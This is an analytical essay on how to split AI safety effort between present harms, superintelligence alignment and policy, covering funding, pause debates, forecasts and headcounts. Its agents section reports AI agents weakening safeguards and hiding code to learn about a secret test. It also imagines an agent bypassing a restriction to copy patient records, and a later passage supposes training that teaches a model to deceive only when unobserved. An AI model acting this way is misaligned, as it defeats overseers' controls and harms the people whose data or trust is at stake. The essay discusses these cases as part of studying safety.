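Krakovna's essay on the Future of Life Institute's website is also the clearest argument that the two kinds of work don't compete for resources. She pointed out that much of the money for advanced AI safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, who would probably not have paid for safety work that was useful only on current systems. She compared the funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The two problems also tended to attract different people, since those who care mainly about social justice are more likely to study algorithmic bias and those who care mainly about the long-run future are more likely to study superintelligence. The field was still so small that it had taken hardly anyone from other work.

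*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gives a reason to accept the point about donors. People who start from concern for future generations look for whatever could most change humanity's long-run course, so they weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming rather than against biased software. Without alignment research, much of its money might have gone to preventing nuclear war.

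The argument that money for alignment research would not otherwise have gone to present harms is weaker now than it was in 2018, because governments have begun to fund the research. Loi and colleagues cite the UK's Alignment Project, which has backing from governments, companies and philanthropists. A philanthropist who cares only about the far future would not have paid for audits of welfare software, but a government might have.

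The work has also changed since 2015, when a mathematician proving theorems about shutdown buttons probably wouldn't have audited hiring software instead. Someone who now trains classifiers to read a language model's internal activity could do either alignment research or auditing. O'Sullivan claims that young researchers now follow money and prestige towards superintelligence and away from present harms. This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and Bristow and colleagues note that people in alignment dispute that such an imbalance exists.

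Loi and colleagues also cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. That total shows that alignment has rich supporters, but whether other work lost money depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Suppose donors give $100 million to alignment, and without it they would have given $95 million to other long-run causes and $5 million to work on present harms. The overlap is only 5%, but if work on present harms has a total budget of $20 million, another $5 million would have increased it by a quarter. Krakovna could therefore be right that the funding pools barely overlap, and the critics could still be right that the overlap hurts the smaller field.

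Universities and public funders could provide better evidence because they support both kinds of work. A researcher could compare those that started alignment programmes with similar ones that didn't, to see whether grants and doctoral places for work on present harms grew more slowly afterwards. Loi and colleagues suggest that competition can also happen within alignment budgets, where research on extinction may leave too little for problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

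### Is the problem too speculative?

In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes them contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". If superintelligence is not an actual risk, spending even a little money on aligning it is a waste.

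The AI Now Institute supports its doubts with a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was a reasonable argument at the time, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and experts now commonly expect AGI within a few years. Some doubts remain. When Kapoor and colleagues gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But uncertainty about whether the problem is three or fifteen years away doesn't make it too speculative to study.

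Loi and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection, which better forecasts would not remove. Anyone can check the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but the probability that AI will cause human extinction comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. They object that multiplying this number by trillions of future lives produces a figure that looks measured but is still based on a guess.

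Loi and colleagues are right to distrust precise figures, but the case for studying the problem doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. If there is a 1% chance that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. At one chance in ten thousand, it is still 800,000. These probabilities are guesses, but anyone who ignores the problem is implicitly guessing zero. Loi and colleagues warn of a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries stop cooperating, and humanity can't deal with threats to its existence. That chain is worth studying even though nobody has observed it often enough to calculate its probability either.

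Their moral objection is harder to answer. If larger benefits elsewhere can't outweigh basic rights, then they can't justify violating those rights, however many lives are at stake. A government that believes this can't excuse a discriminatory welfare system by pointing to its spending on superintelligence. But the principle limits what governments and companies may do to people, and it doesn't mean that a mathematician violates anyone's rights by choosing to study corrigibility.

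### Proposals for cooperation

Baum calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and thinks they are arguing with the wrong people. His example of a presentist is Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who wrote in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction from racism and sexism in existing software. Baum points out that both sides can appeal to the principle that all lives matter equally. By that principle, it is wrong for software to recommend longer sentences for black defendants and wrong to ignore people who haven't been born yet.

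He would rather divide the field into people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who want to benefit society could then work together on three things.

To make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, Baum recommends starting with present issues, because most researchers find these easier to take seriously. He expects the habit to last, so that people who now worry about medical software will worry about more advanced systems when those arrive.

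They could do technical research that applies to any AI system. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm. It discusses near-term systems, but Amodei considered the problems equally relevant to later ones. People on both sides praised the paper.

People working on present harms and people working on long-run risks could both support policies that stay useful as the technology changes, such as hiring AI experts into government and writing laws in general terms. A rule that names one type of software may be obsolete in five years, so a law could instead set a duty to choose the less harmful design, which could apply to any system.

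Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people concerned with the long term should follow current debates, because the policies, research directions and partnerships that form now could shape what happens later. They add that people concerned with the short term could use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons without having to persuade each other. For example, one legislator might vote for independent testing of AI models because of discrimination and another because of superintelligence.

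These proposals would prevent a lot of needless argument. They are less helpful to a funder who has one grant left and must choose between good applications for work on shutdown theorems, meant to help make a superintelligence accept correction, and for an audit of biased software that people face today. Most projects of either kind do not help with the other problem.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the best example of work that addresses both present harms and the long-run problem. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* presents it as a way to find out why a system goes wrong and gain the ability to fix it. Suppose a bank's model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group, although nobody gave it their ethnicity. A researcher who can read the network might find that it infers ethnicity from addresses and first names, and that this affects its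 decisions. Similar methods have shown that a language model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, and overseers of a more capable system would need to know when this happens.

But the two uses don't require equally strong tools. The bank's model has no incentive to hide anything, so a method that works on it might fail on a system that benefits from misleading its overseers. A lab concerned only with banks' models could stop improving its tools much earlier.

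### A legislator's time

The two causes compete most clearly for legislators' time, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. Suppose a committee spends four days a year on AI, all on present harms. If concern about superintelligence takes two of those days, present harms lose half their time. But that concern might instead persuade the committee to spend ten days on AI, five on each subject. Present harms would then get a smaller share of the AI hearings but one more day than before. Critics tend to look at the share, while people who want cooperation hope for a larger total. Counting the hearing days spent on each subject over the past decade would show which group is closer to the truth.

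Critics' examples are mixed evidence. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. He acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder concerned about superintelligence had access to an important office, but not that the senators neglected anything as a result.

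The UK House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Its committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The definition of "AI safety" can also determine who is consulted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) imagines a world in which the term means only the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. Politicians seeking advice on AI safety would then leave out experts on discrimination, and companies could talk about safety while resisting effective rules on their current products. Specialists can help avoid this by saying "superintelligence alignment" when that is what they mean.

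### Agents that exceed their instructions

By 2026, AI agents were doing things their developers had neither asked for nor wanted, such as weakening OpenAI's safeguards or hiding code to learn about a secret test. Both sides had previously assumed that misaligned AI was a future problem and that present harms came from bias, misuse and careless design.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that predictions of catastrophe are still "rooted in sci-fi scenarios" and don't help anyone find realistic policies. In one of these scenarios, rogue AI systems hack out of the environment that contains them and then design a virus. He does consider the escape plausible, and says it is already happening.

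A single failure can concern both AI ethics and alignment. Suppose a company sends an AI agent to collect statistics from a health service's website. The agent reaches a restricted page, bypasses the restriction, and copies patients' records to finish its task. AI ethics has long covered such breaches of privacy, and alignment researchers have long studied their cause here, a system that treats a deliberate restriction as an obstacle. A law requiring companies to report such breaches within days would help the patients and give researchers a record of how often agents override restrictions.

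Many present harms have nothing to do with agents exceeding their instructions. Software that sets a punishing pace in a warehouse may be doing exactly what its owner wants. O'Sullivan also describes how Musk's AI company releases nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air in Boxtown, a largely black, working-class community in Memphis. A perfectly aligned model would need just as much electricity. The people harmed need labour law, pollution limits and someone to hold accountable, and progress on superintelligence alignment would not give them any of these.

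The 2026 incidents also differ from the failure the specialists fear most, because OpenAI found out what its agents had done and could repair the safeguards.

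## Should forecasting and politics come first?

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over its research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought governments might act if public opinion kept shifting, because policymakers had been discussing the danger more often and more sensibly since the release of ChatGPT.

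MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless actors. MIRI continued some technical alignment research, though with less hope for it than before, and built up a technical governance team, which studies questions such as how countries could check that others were obeying a halt.

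In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who had spent years on the technical problem, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign about extinction risk, with plans for cinema advertisements and for outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubts that the campaign will persuade anyone new. According to rcc, the campaign's video never defines superintelligence, which viewers may confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The video also appeals to a horror of extinction that people already feel, without explaining why superintelligence would cause extinction. Another reader replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone, so a reminder may be enough.

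MIRI had originally left politics to others because its staff were better at mathematics. Comparative advantage can still favour a switch if the other work becomes important enough. In the earlier example of the mathematician and the lawyer, both should write policy briefs once a brief is worth more than two theorems, and MIRI had in effect decided that policy work had become that valuable. The risk is that researchers who switch will have little influence on governments while their pessimism discourages others from doing technical research.

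Some donors reasoned similarly. *where i am donating in 2024* puts policy ahead of alignment research because of a "disturbingly high probability" that the research won't succeed before superintelligence arrives. That is not quite enough reason to prefer policy, because a campaign for a pause may fail too. A donor needs to know how much an extra dollar improves the odds of each, and a small improvement to a low chance can still be the better use of the money.

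### What two days are worth

There is a simple argument that even good researchers should consider leaving research to help delay superintelligence, which would give other researchers more time. A researcher with n years left before superintelligence arrives will contribute n researcher-years. Someone who delays its arrival by m years for p researchers contributes m × p. If n = 5 and p = 1,000, a delay of two days adds 2/365 × 1,000, or about 5.5 researcher-years, which is more than the five the researcher would have contributed by staying in research.

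Two days is only what one person has to achieve. If 100 of the thousand researchers left, the other 900 would need almost seven more months to do the same total work, and if 500 left, the rest would need five more years. So the formula can justify sending a few well-placed people into politics without justifying a mass move.

Few people can be sure of causing any delay. A 1% chance of causing a six-month delay is worth about the same as a certain delay of two days. Someone who advises a head of government might have that chance, but a typical mathematician who starts writing to legislators probably doesn't.

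The formula also assumes that delay is achievable. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common criticisms of one detailed proposal for an internationally coordinated slowdown. Some critics think the American or Chinese government would never agree to it. Others think that governments see AI as more of a race than the plan assumes, or that companies will solve alignment anyway because the market rewards it. The criticism that a government would refuse is the most damaging here, because if one country halts and its rival continues, superintelligence may arrive only a little later.

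A halt may also delay AI progress by less than its own length. Suppose a treaty freezes hardware and investment for a year but lets researchers keep improving algorithms. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, algorithms alone would produce about 45% of a normal year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the halt would delay the next system by about six and a half months.

Alignment researchers must also make good use of the time. The essay *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which is hostile to the pause movement, argues that the movement's supporters never explain why going slower would produce more care or wiser decisions. It allows one exception, Yudkowsky's hope of waiting for advances in human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability shouldn't be attempting to align a superintelligence at all. They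 would use a long halt to make people cleverer, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those cleverer people. This plan needs decades, or a breakthrough that nobody can schedule, so giving today's thousand researchers a few extra days would not help it.

But the essay is too sweeping about everyone else, because a delay allows more time for serial research, which extra people can't shorten much. The formula counts only total researcher-years, so it undervalues delay.

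A halt may help experimenters less than theorists, because if it stops companies from training more capable models, experimenters can't study how those models behave. The lack of models to study was a serious problem before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to work on and mostly theorised or ran toy experiments. It would be a smaller problem now, because researchers are still far from understanding the models they already have.

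Finally, some researchers are more productive than others. Someone who does five times as much useful work as the average would have to cause a delay of about nine days to justify leaving. That is still short, so differences in productivity weaken the argument much less than doubts about whether one person can cause any delay do.

When the delay happens may matter more than who causes it. A month's delay today gives a thousand researchers about 83 researcher-years of work. If AI systems were doing the work of 100,000 alignment researchers, the same delay would provide more than 8,000 researcher-years, provided that people could trust the results. Anyone who believes this has a reason to save a pause for later, and much of the political argument of late 2026 has been about when to pause.

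### What forecasting adds

Forecasts help a research group decide how long its projects can take and which skills it will need, but they have not been very accurate lately. Todd compared predictions with what had happened by autumn 2026. The two benchmark forecasts in the table were made by Todd, who was more bullish than most.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
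| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person takes | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

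The mathematical forecast was too late by about 28 years. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

Todd identifies two mistakes in the earlier forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score rises once it starts to move. An improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

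Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over programmers' work and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months and sixteen months, respectively. Company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

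Todd corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so bringing every date forward in response would be a mistake. A planner who adjusts a recent forecast for the errors of 2024 may correct them twice.

A safer approach is to check how a plan performs if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a team can do three two-year projects in a row or one six-year project, which would be worth five of the short ones if finished and nothing otherwise. The team thinks there is a 90% chance that superintelligence won't have arrived after two years, a 70% chance after four and a 50% chance after six. The short projects have a total expected value of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1, which is less than the long project's 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. But if the true chances are 70%, 40% and 20%, the short projects are worth 1.3 and the long one 1.0.

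The team could avoid much of this risk by designing the long project so that its first two years produce something useful. It could also base the timing of some decisions on what AI can do instead of on the year. For example, it might agree to move its mathematicians from proving theorems to checking definitions as soon as AI can prove most of the theorems they need. A team that made this rule in 2024 would have switched on time without predicting when AI would get this good at mathematics.

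AI's unexpected progress in mathematics also shows that people can misjudge the order in which it acquires skills. MIRI once selected its researchers for mathematical ability, and AI now supplies a great deal of it. A plan that depends on one human skill staying scarce can therefore fail even if its author guessed the arrival date correctly.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is bad news for people who hope that disruption will persuade politicians to act. AI can become much more capable while most voters' jobs change little, so legislators may feel little pressure until very late.

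### Stop now, or save the lead for later?

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they do safety work or think their company is better than its competitors.

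*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's case before attacking it. Alexander distinguishes between Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything people might do without one. He prefers Plan A and wants people to keep pursuing it. But he thinks it will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where Plan C succeeded. He argues that Plan C needs cautious companies with good safety staff at the front of the race, and that SURA would remove them.

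In the version of Plan C at the centre of the dispute, cautious companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity survives 90% of the time under Plan A and 50% of the time under Plan C, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%. The table shows how this changes if a SURA campaign raises the chance of Plan A to 15% but reduces survival under Plan C by a tenth. It also shows the same calculation for someone much more pessimistic about Plan C.

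| Survival under Plan C without the campaign | Overall survival without it | Overall survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 52% |
| 10% | 18% | 21% |

The campaign does harm in the first case and good in the second. People who agree about politics can therefore disagree about SURA if they disagree about how hard alignment is. Evidence about that difficulty can help people choose the best political strategy, which is a reason not to put politics entirely ahead of technical research.

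Mowshowitz accepts that, given the uncertainty, people should prepare for a world without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that SURA damages Plan C. Many actions help both plans. Plan C would suffer if every careful employee left, but a few more resignations or public warnings might help it. In that case, a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A without lowering the chance of survival under Plan C.

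*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander chose a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on new capabilities, defines the pause in terms that suit its own teams, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

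Irving thinks it may be harder to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do than to get it to simply stop for three months, even though the promise requires nothing until the rivals agree. To honour the promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors were doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that simply stops doesn't need that evidence, but it gives up some of its lead, which Alexander wants to protect.

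In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. Safety measures such as extra monitoring or a delayed release cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is well ahead. If the leaders paused, their followers would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, so there is less need to hurry. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

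Decker explains how a lead lets a company be cautious, but a company can also use its lead to build products. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Plan C requires a much bigger sacrifice, just when the most valuable product in history is nearly ready.

The lead may also be short. If a company is four months ahead and keeps one month in reserve, it has three months for alignment. If the problem still requires three years of steps that must be done in order, AI would have to speed up every step twelvefold. Such a speedup seems least likely for conceptual research.

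Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he appeals to earlier essays in which Alexander urged people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander favoured "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric because good arguments are easier to find for true claims, while violence works equally well for either side.

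Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any group that believes itself to be good can adopt it. He sees it as equivalent to the cruder view that America must win the race before its enemies do. If three companies each think they are careful and the other two are reckless, all three will speed up, and each will blame the others for the race.

Alexander replied that the comparison misrepresents his position. Pace (2026) quotes the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, while expressing "deep distaste" for Alexander's view. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. So he and Buterin both prefer bargaining to racing, but they disagree about what a careful company should do while there is no bargain. Buterin's objection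 still has force on that question, because racing in the meantime can make a bargain harder to reach.

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people around her worry too much about stopping AI for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She thinks humanity is very unlikely to abandon AI for good, and compares those who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also doesn't believe that involving the public is very dangerous.

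The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite view of a restart in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, which attributes much recent progress to a surge of investment that depends on confidence. A pause could end that surge, and afterwards AI would improve only as fast as computer chips do. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so sees the possible loss of investment as a strong reason to continue.

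wolajacy's economic point seems plausible, but it supports a long delay and not a permanent one. Chips would keep getting cheaper, and eventually a smaller investment would buy what a huge one buys today. For people who want time for alignment research, the fragility of investment is even encouraging, since it suggests that a short pause could buy more time than its organisers asked for. It should worry them as well, because much of the money for studying advanced models comes from the same companies.

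### Splitting the effort

Two LessWrong users, Herd and cousin_it (2026), wrote *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* by debating in private, exchanging statements and revising them in response to each other until both were content to publish. They report that they persuaded each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot", which hadn't happened in their previous debate. Two people are a very small sample, but this suggests that some of the public disagreement would shrink if people had to answer each other's best arguments before publishing.

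Anyone dividing money in this way should also consider whether some alignment work hides warning signs. Suppose a model deceives its users in ten widely reported incidents a year, and the number falls to one after its developer trains it on those cases. Everyone is safer if the training removed the tendency to deceive. But if it only taught the model to deceive when nobody would notice, the danger is as great as before, and legislators see fewer incidents that would give them reason to act.

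This counts mainly against repairing visible faults without finding their cause, not against alignment research as a whole. Some alignment research creates warnings, such as experiments that reveal hidden objectives or a theorem showing that a popular safety method fails. Even when a repair doesn't find the cause, withholding it to persuade politicians has an obvious moral problem, because models would keep harming people. A developer can reduce the conflict by publishing the original incidents along with the results of the repair, so that legislators still learn about the fault.

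### What a solution would leave undone

In their 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a different reason to work on politics early, one that would hold even if alignment were certain to succeed. An aligned superintelligence does what somebody intends, and that somebody could be a small group that wants to seize power. AI could also help people invent new weapons, and societies would have to decide whether digital minds have rights and who may claim resources in space.

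One argument for solving alignment first is that people could then ask the aligned system for advice about everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for such help. Others can't, because people may have to deal with them before the system exists or may be unable to undo the results. For example, advice about preventing a coup is of little use to citizens after the coup, especially if the people who carried it out control the system.

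Speed makes this worse. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, governments would have about 31 hours to handle a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days. A legislature that took two years to pass a law would be passing it after the equivalent of twenty years of change.

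## How is effort divided now, and how could one choose a better division?

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. Others in the field still use his estimate.

McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an informed guess at how many full-time workers each had. This method misses people who work on safety part of the time, such as academics who also do ordinary language-model research. It probably undercounts safety staff at companies too. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had about 30, but a reader replied that its safety team already had more than 40.

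Policy work seems to have grown much faster than technical work. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical researchers and 100 others, so the number of technical researchers doubled in three years while the number of others grew fivefold. Some of this apparent growth comes from a more complete list of organisations.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026, but in May Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people. The same growth rate, about 40% a year, gives nearly 1,700 by December. Abramovitch was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser), who was MIRI's director when it chose its specialism and now helps to run Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that even 1,400 was probably too low for May, because McAleese had missed company staff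 and academics.

Company teams are especially hard to count because many employees spend only part of their time on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Governments also employ people to work on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, though they work on much more than alignment.

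### Money

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity that gets most of its own money from Coefficient. In 2025 Coefficient, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million by itself. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
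|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

These four funders expect their combined giving to rise from $490 million to $1.7 billion in a year. The totals cover every kind of AI safety work and may count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

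Philanthropic funding for AI safety could grow substantially. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI have listed their shares. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 comes to less than $5 billion.

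Much less money goes specifically to alignment. Open Philanthropy funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that the fund in that headline, the Alignment Project, had grown to £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The government also promised a second round for the summer, but a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, according to the fund's page, UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

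Very few people decide where philanthropic money for AI safety goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He writes that if nobody fills the post, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

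Scott Alexander was puzzled by this, because he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser said some good groups still lack money because they want a wider range of funders, some because they are waiting for Coefficient to review them, and some because they would use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He added that most of his new staff's time would go into finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

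This shortage probably hurts theoretical work on superintelligence more than most other work. A grantmaker can judge a team that tests chatbots partly by asking whether companies use its tests. To judge a new theory of agents, the grantmaker needs an expert, and experts disagree about which theories are good. Grantmakers in a hurry will therefore tend to choose work whose value is easier to judge.

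### How much of it is for superintelligence?

Nobody publishes a figure for how effort is divided, but a funder's list of topics gives a rough idea. Open Philanthropy (2025) named about twenty areas when it invited proposals for technical research. Only one, "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", mentions superintelligence by name. Four others plausibly belong with it: estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internal workings (as ARC tries to do), designing networks that are easier to understand, studying in theory what kinds of model training tends to produce, and clarifying the risks from powerful AI.

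So the share is between one and five areas in twenty. If researchers were spread evenly over the areas, that would be 30 to 150 of McAleese's 600. The estimate is crude because the list shows what one funder wanted, and some topics attract far more people than others. Even 30 would be a big increase on the handful MIRI counted in 2014.

If interpretability and human oversight also count, the share rises to more than half. Many researchers in those areas hope their methods will eventually work on systems more capable than their overseers, but they test those methods on current models.

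The same difficulty applies to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Both goals matter for today's agents as well as for a superintelligence.

Knowing when a team would stop helps to classify its work. Suppose researchers build a classifier that detects lies from a model's internal activity. They are doing near-term safety if they stop once it works on the current model, and superintelligence alignment if they go on to train the model to fool the classifier and measure how detection accuracy changes as models get more capable. Both projects could have the same staff and do the same work for the first six months, so counting researchers by job title wouldn't distinguish them. Garg labels individual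 projects by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which is a better start, though a theme such as interpretability still covers both kinds of work.

### One more person

Marginal value is the good done by one more researcher or dollar, given what a field already has. An extremely important field can still have low marginal value if it is crowded.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers work in three fields, and that within each field, every doubling of staff adds the same amount of value (logarithmic returns). If a field has n researchers and an importance weight w, its total value is w × ln n, and one more person adds about w/n.

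| Field | Researchers now | Weight | Value of one more person | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence alignment | 200 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 500 |
| Policy | 300 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 |
| Near-term safety | 500 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 200 |

An extra person would add the most value in superintelligence alignment, two and a half times as much as in policy and about six times as much as in near-term safety. The best split is the one where an extra person would add the same value in every field, which happens when the number of people in each field is proportional to its weight. Moving 300 people from near-term safety to alignment would achieve this split and do as much good as hiring 316 more people and dividing them in the current proportions.

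Now suppose someone gives superintelligence alignment a weight of 0.1 and leaves the other weights unchanged. One more alignment researcher is then worth 0.0005, and the next person should go into policy. The recommendation switches to policy when the alignment weight falls below 0.2. Two people who agree on every headcount can therefore give opposite career advice because they chose different weights.

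They can also agree on every weight and still disagree because they classify the same work differently. Suppose 300 of the 500 people in near-term safety work on interpretability and oversight. If someone counts them as superintelligence alignment researchers, then without anyone changing jobs there are 500 people in alignment, 300 in policy and 200 in near-term safety, which is exactly the best split. Anyone who calls superintelligence alignment neglected should therefore specify which work they mean. The argument is much stronger for methods that have to work when no human can judge the result than for interpretability in general.

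The weights combine importance with tractability, which is how much progress extra effort produces. If superintelligence alignment is five times as important as near-term safety, but doubling its staff solves only a tenth as much of the problem as doubling the near-term staff would, its weight should be half that of near-term safety. People who have spent years on a problem may be poor judges of its tractability, because those who found it hopeless have mostly left.

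The formula also assumes that a field can use everyone who joins it. Suppose 40 of the 200 alignment researchers are experienced enough to supervise others, and each can take on two newcomers a year. The field can then absorb 80 people a year, so moving 300 would take nearly four years unless newcomers soon began to supervise others. Muehlhauser describes a similar limit at Coefficient, which can hire a limited number of early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

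This may explain why the field complains of a talent shortage while turning away thousands of applicants. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. The shortage seems to be of people who can lead or judge projects.

Personal fit can matter more to an individual's choice than any of this. In the example, someone three times as productive in policy as in alignment should choose policy, because they would add 0.003 there and 0.0025 in alignment. Differences that large are common between people who suit a job and people who don't. A programmer who enjoys finding faults in chatbots but has no patience for abstract problems may well do more good in near-term safety, even if it is the most crowded field.

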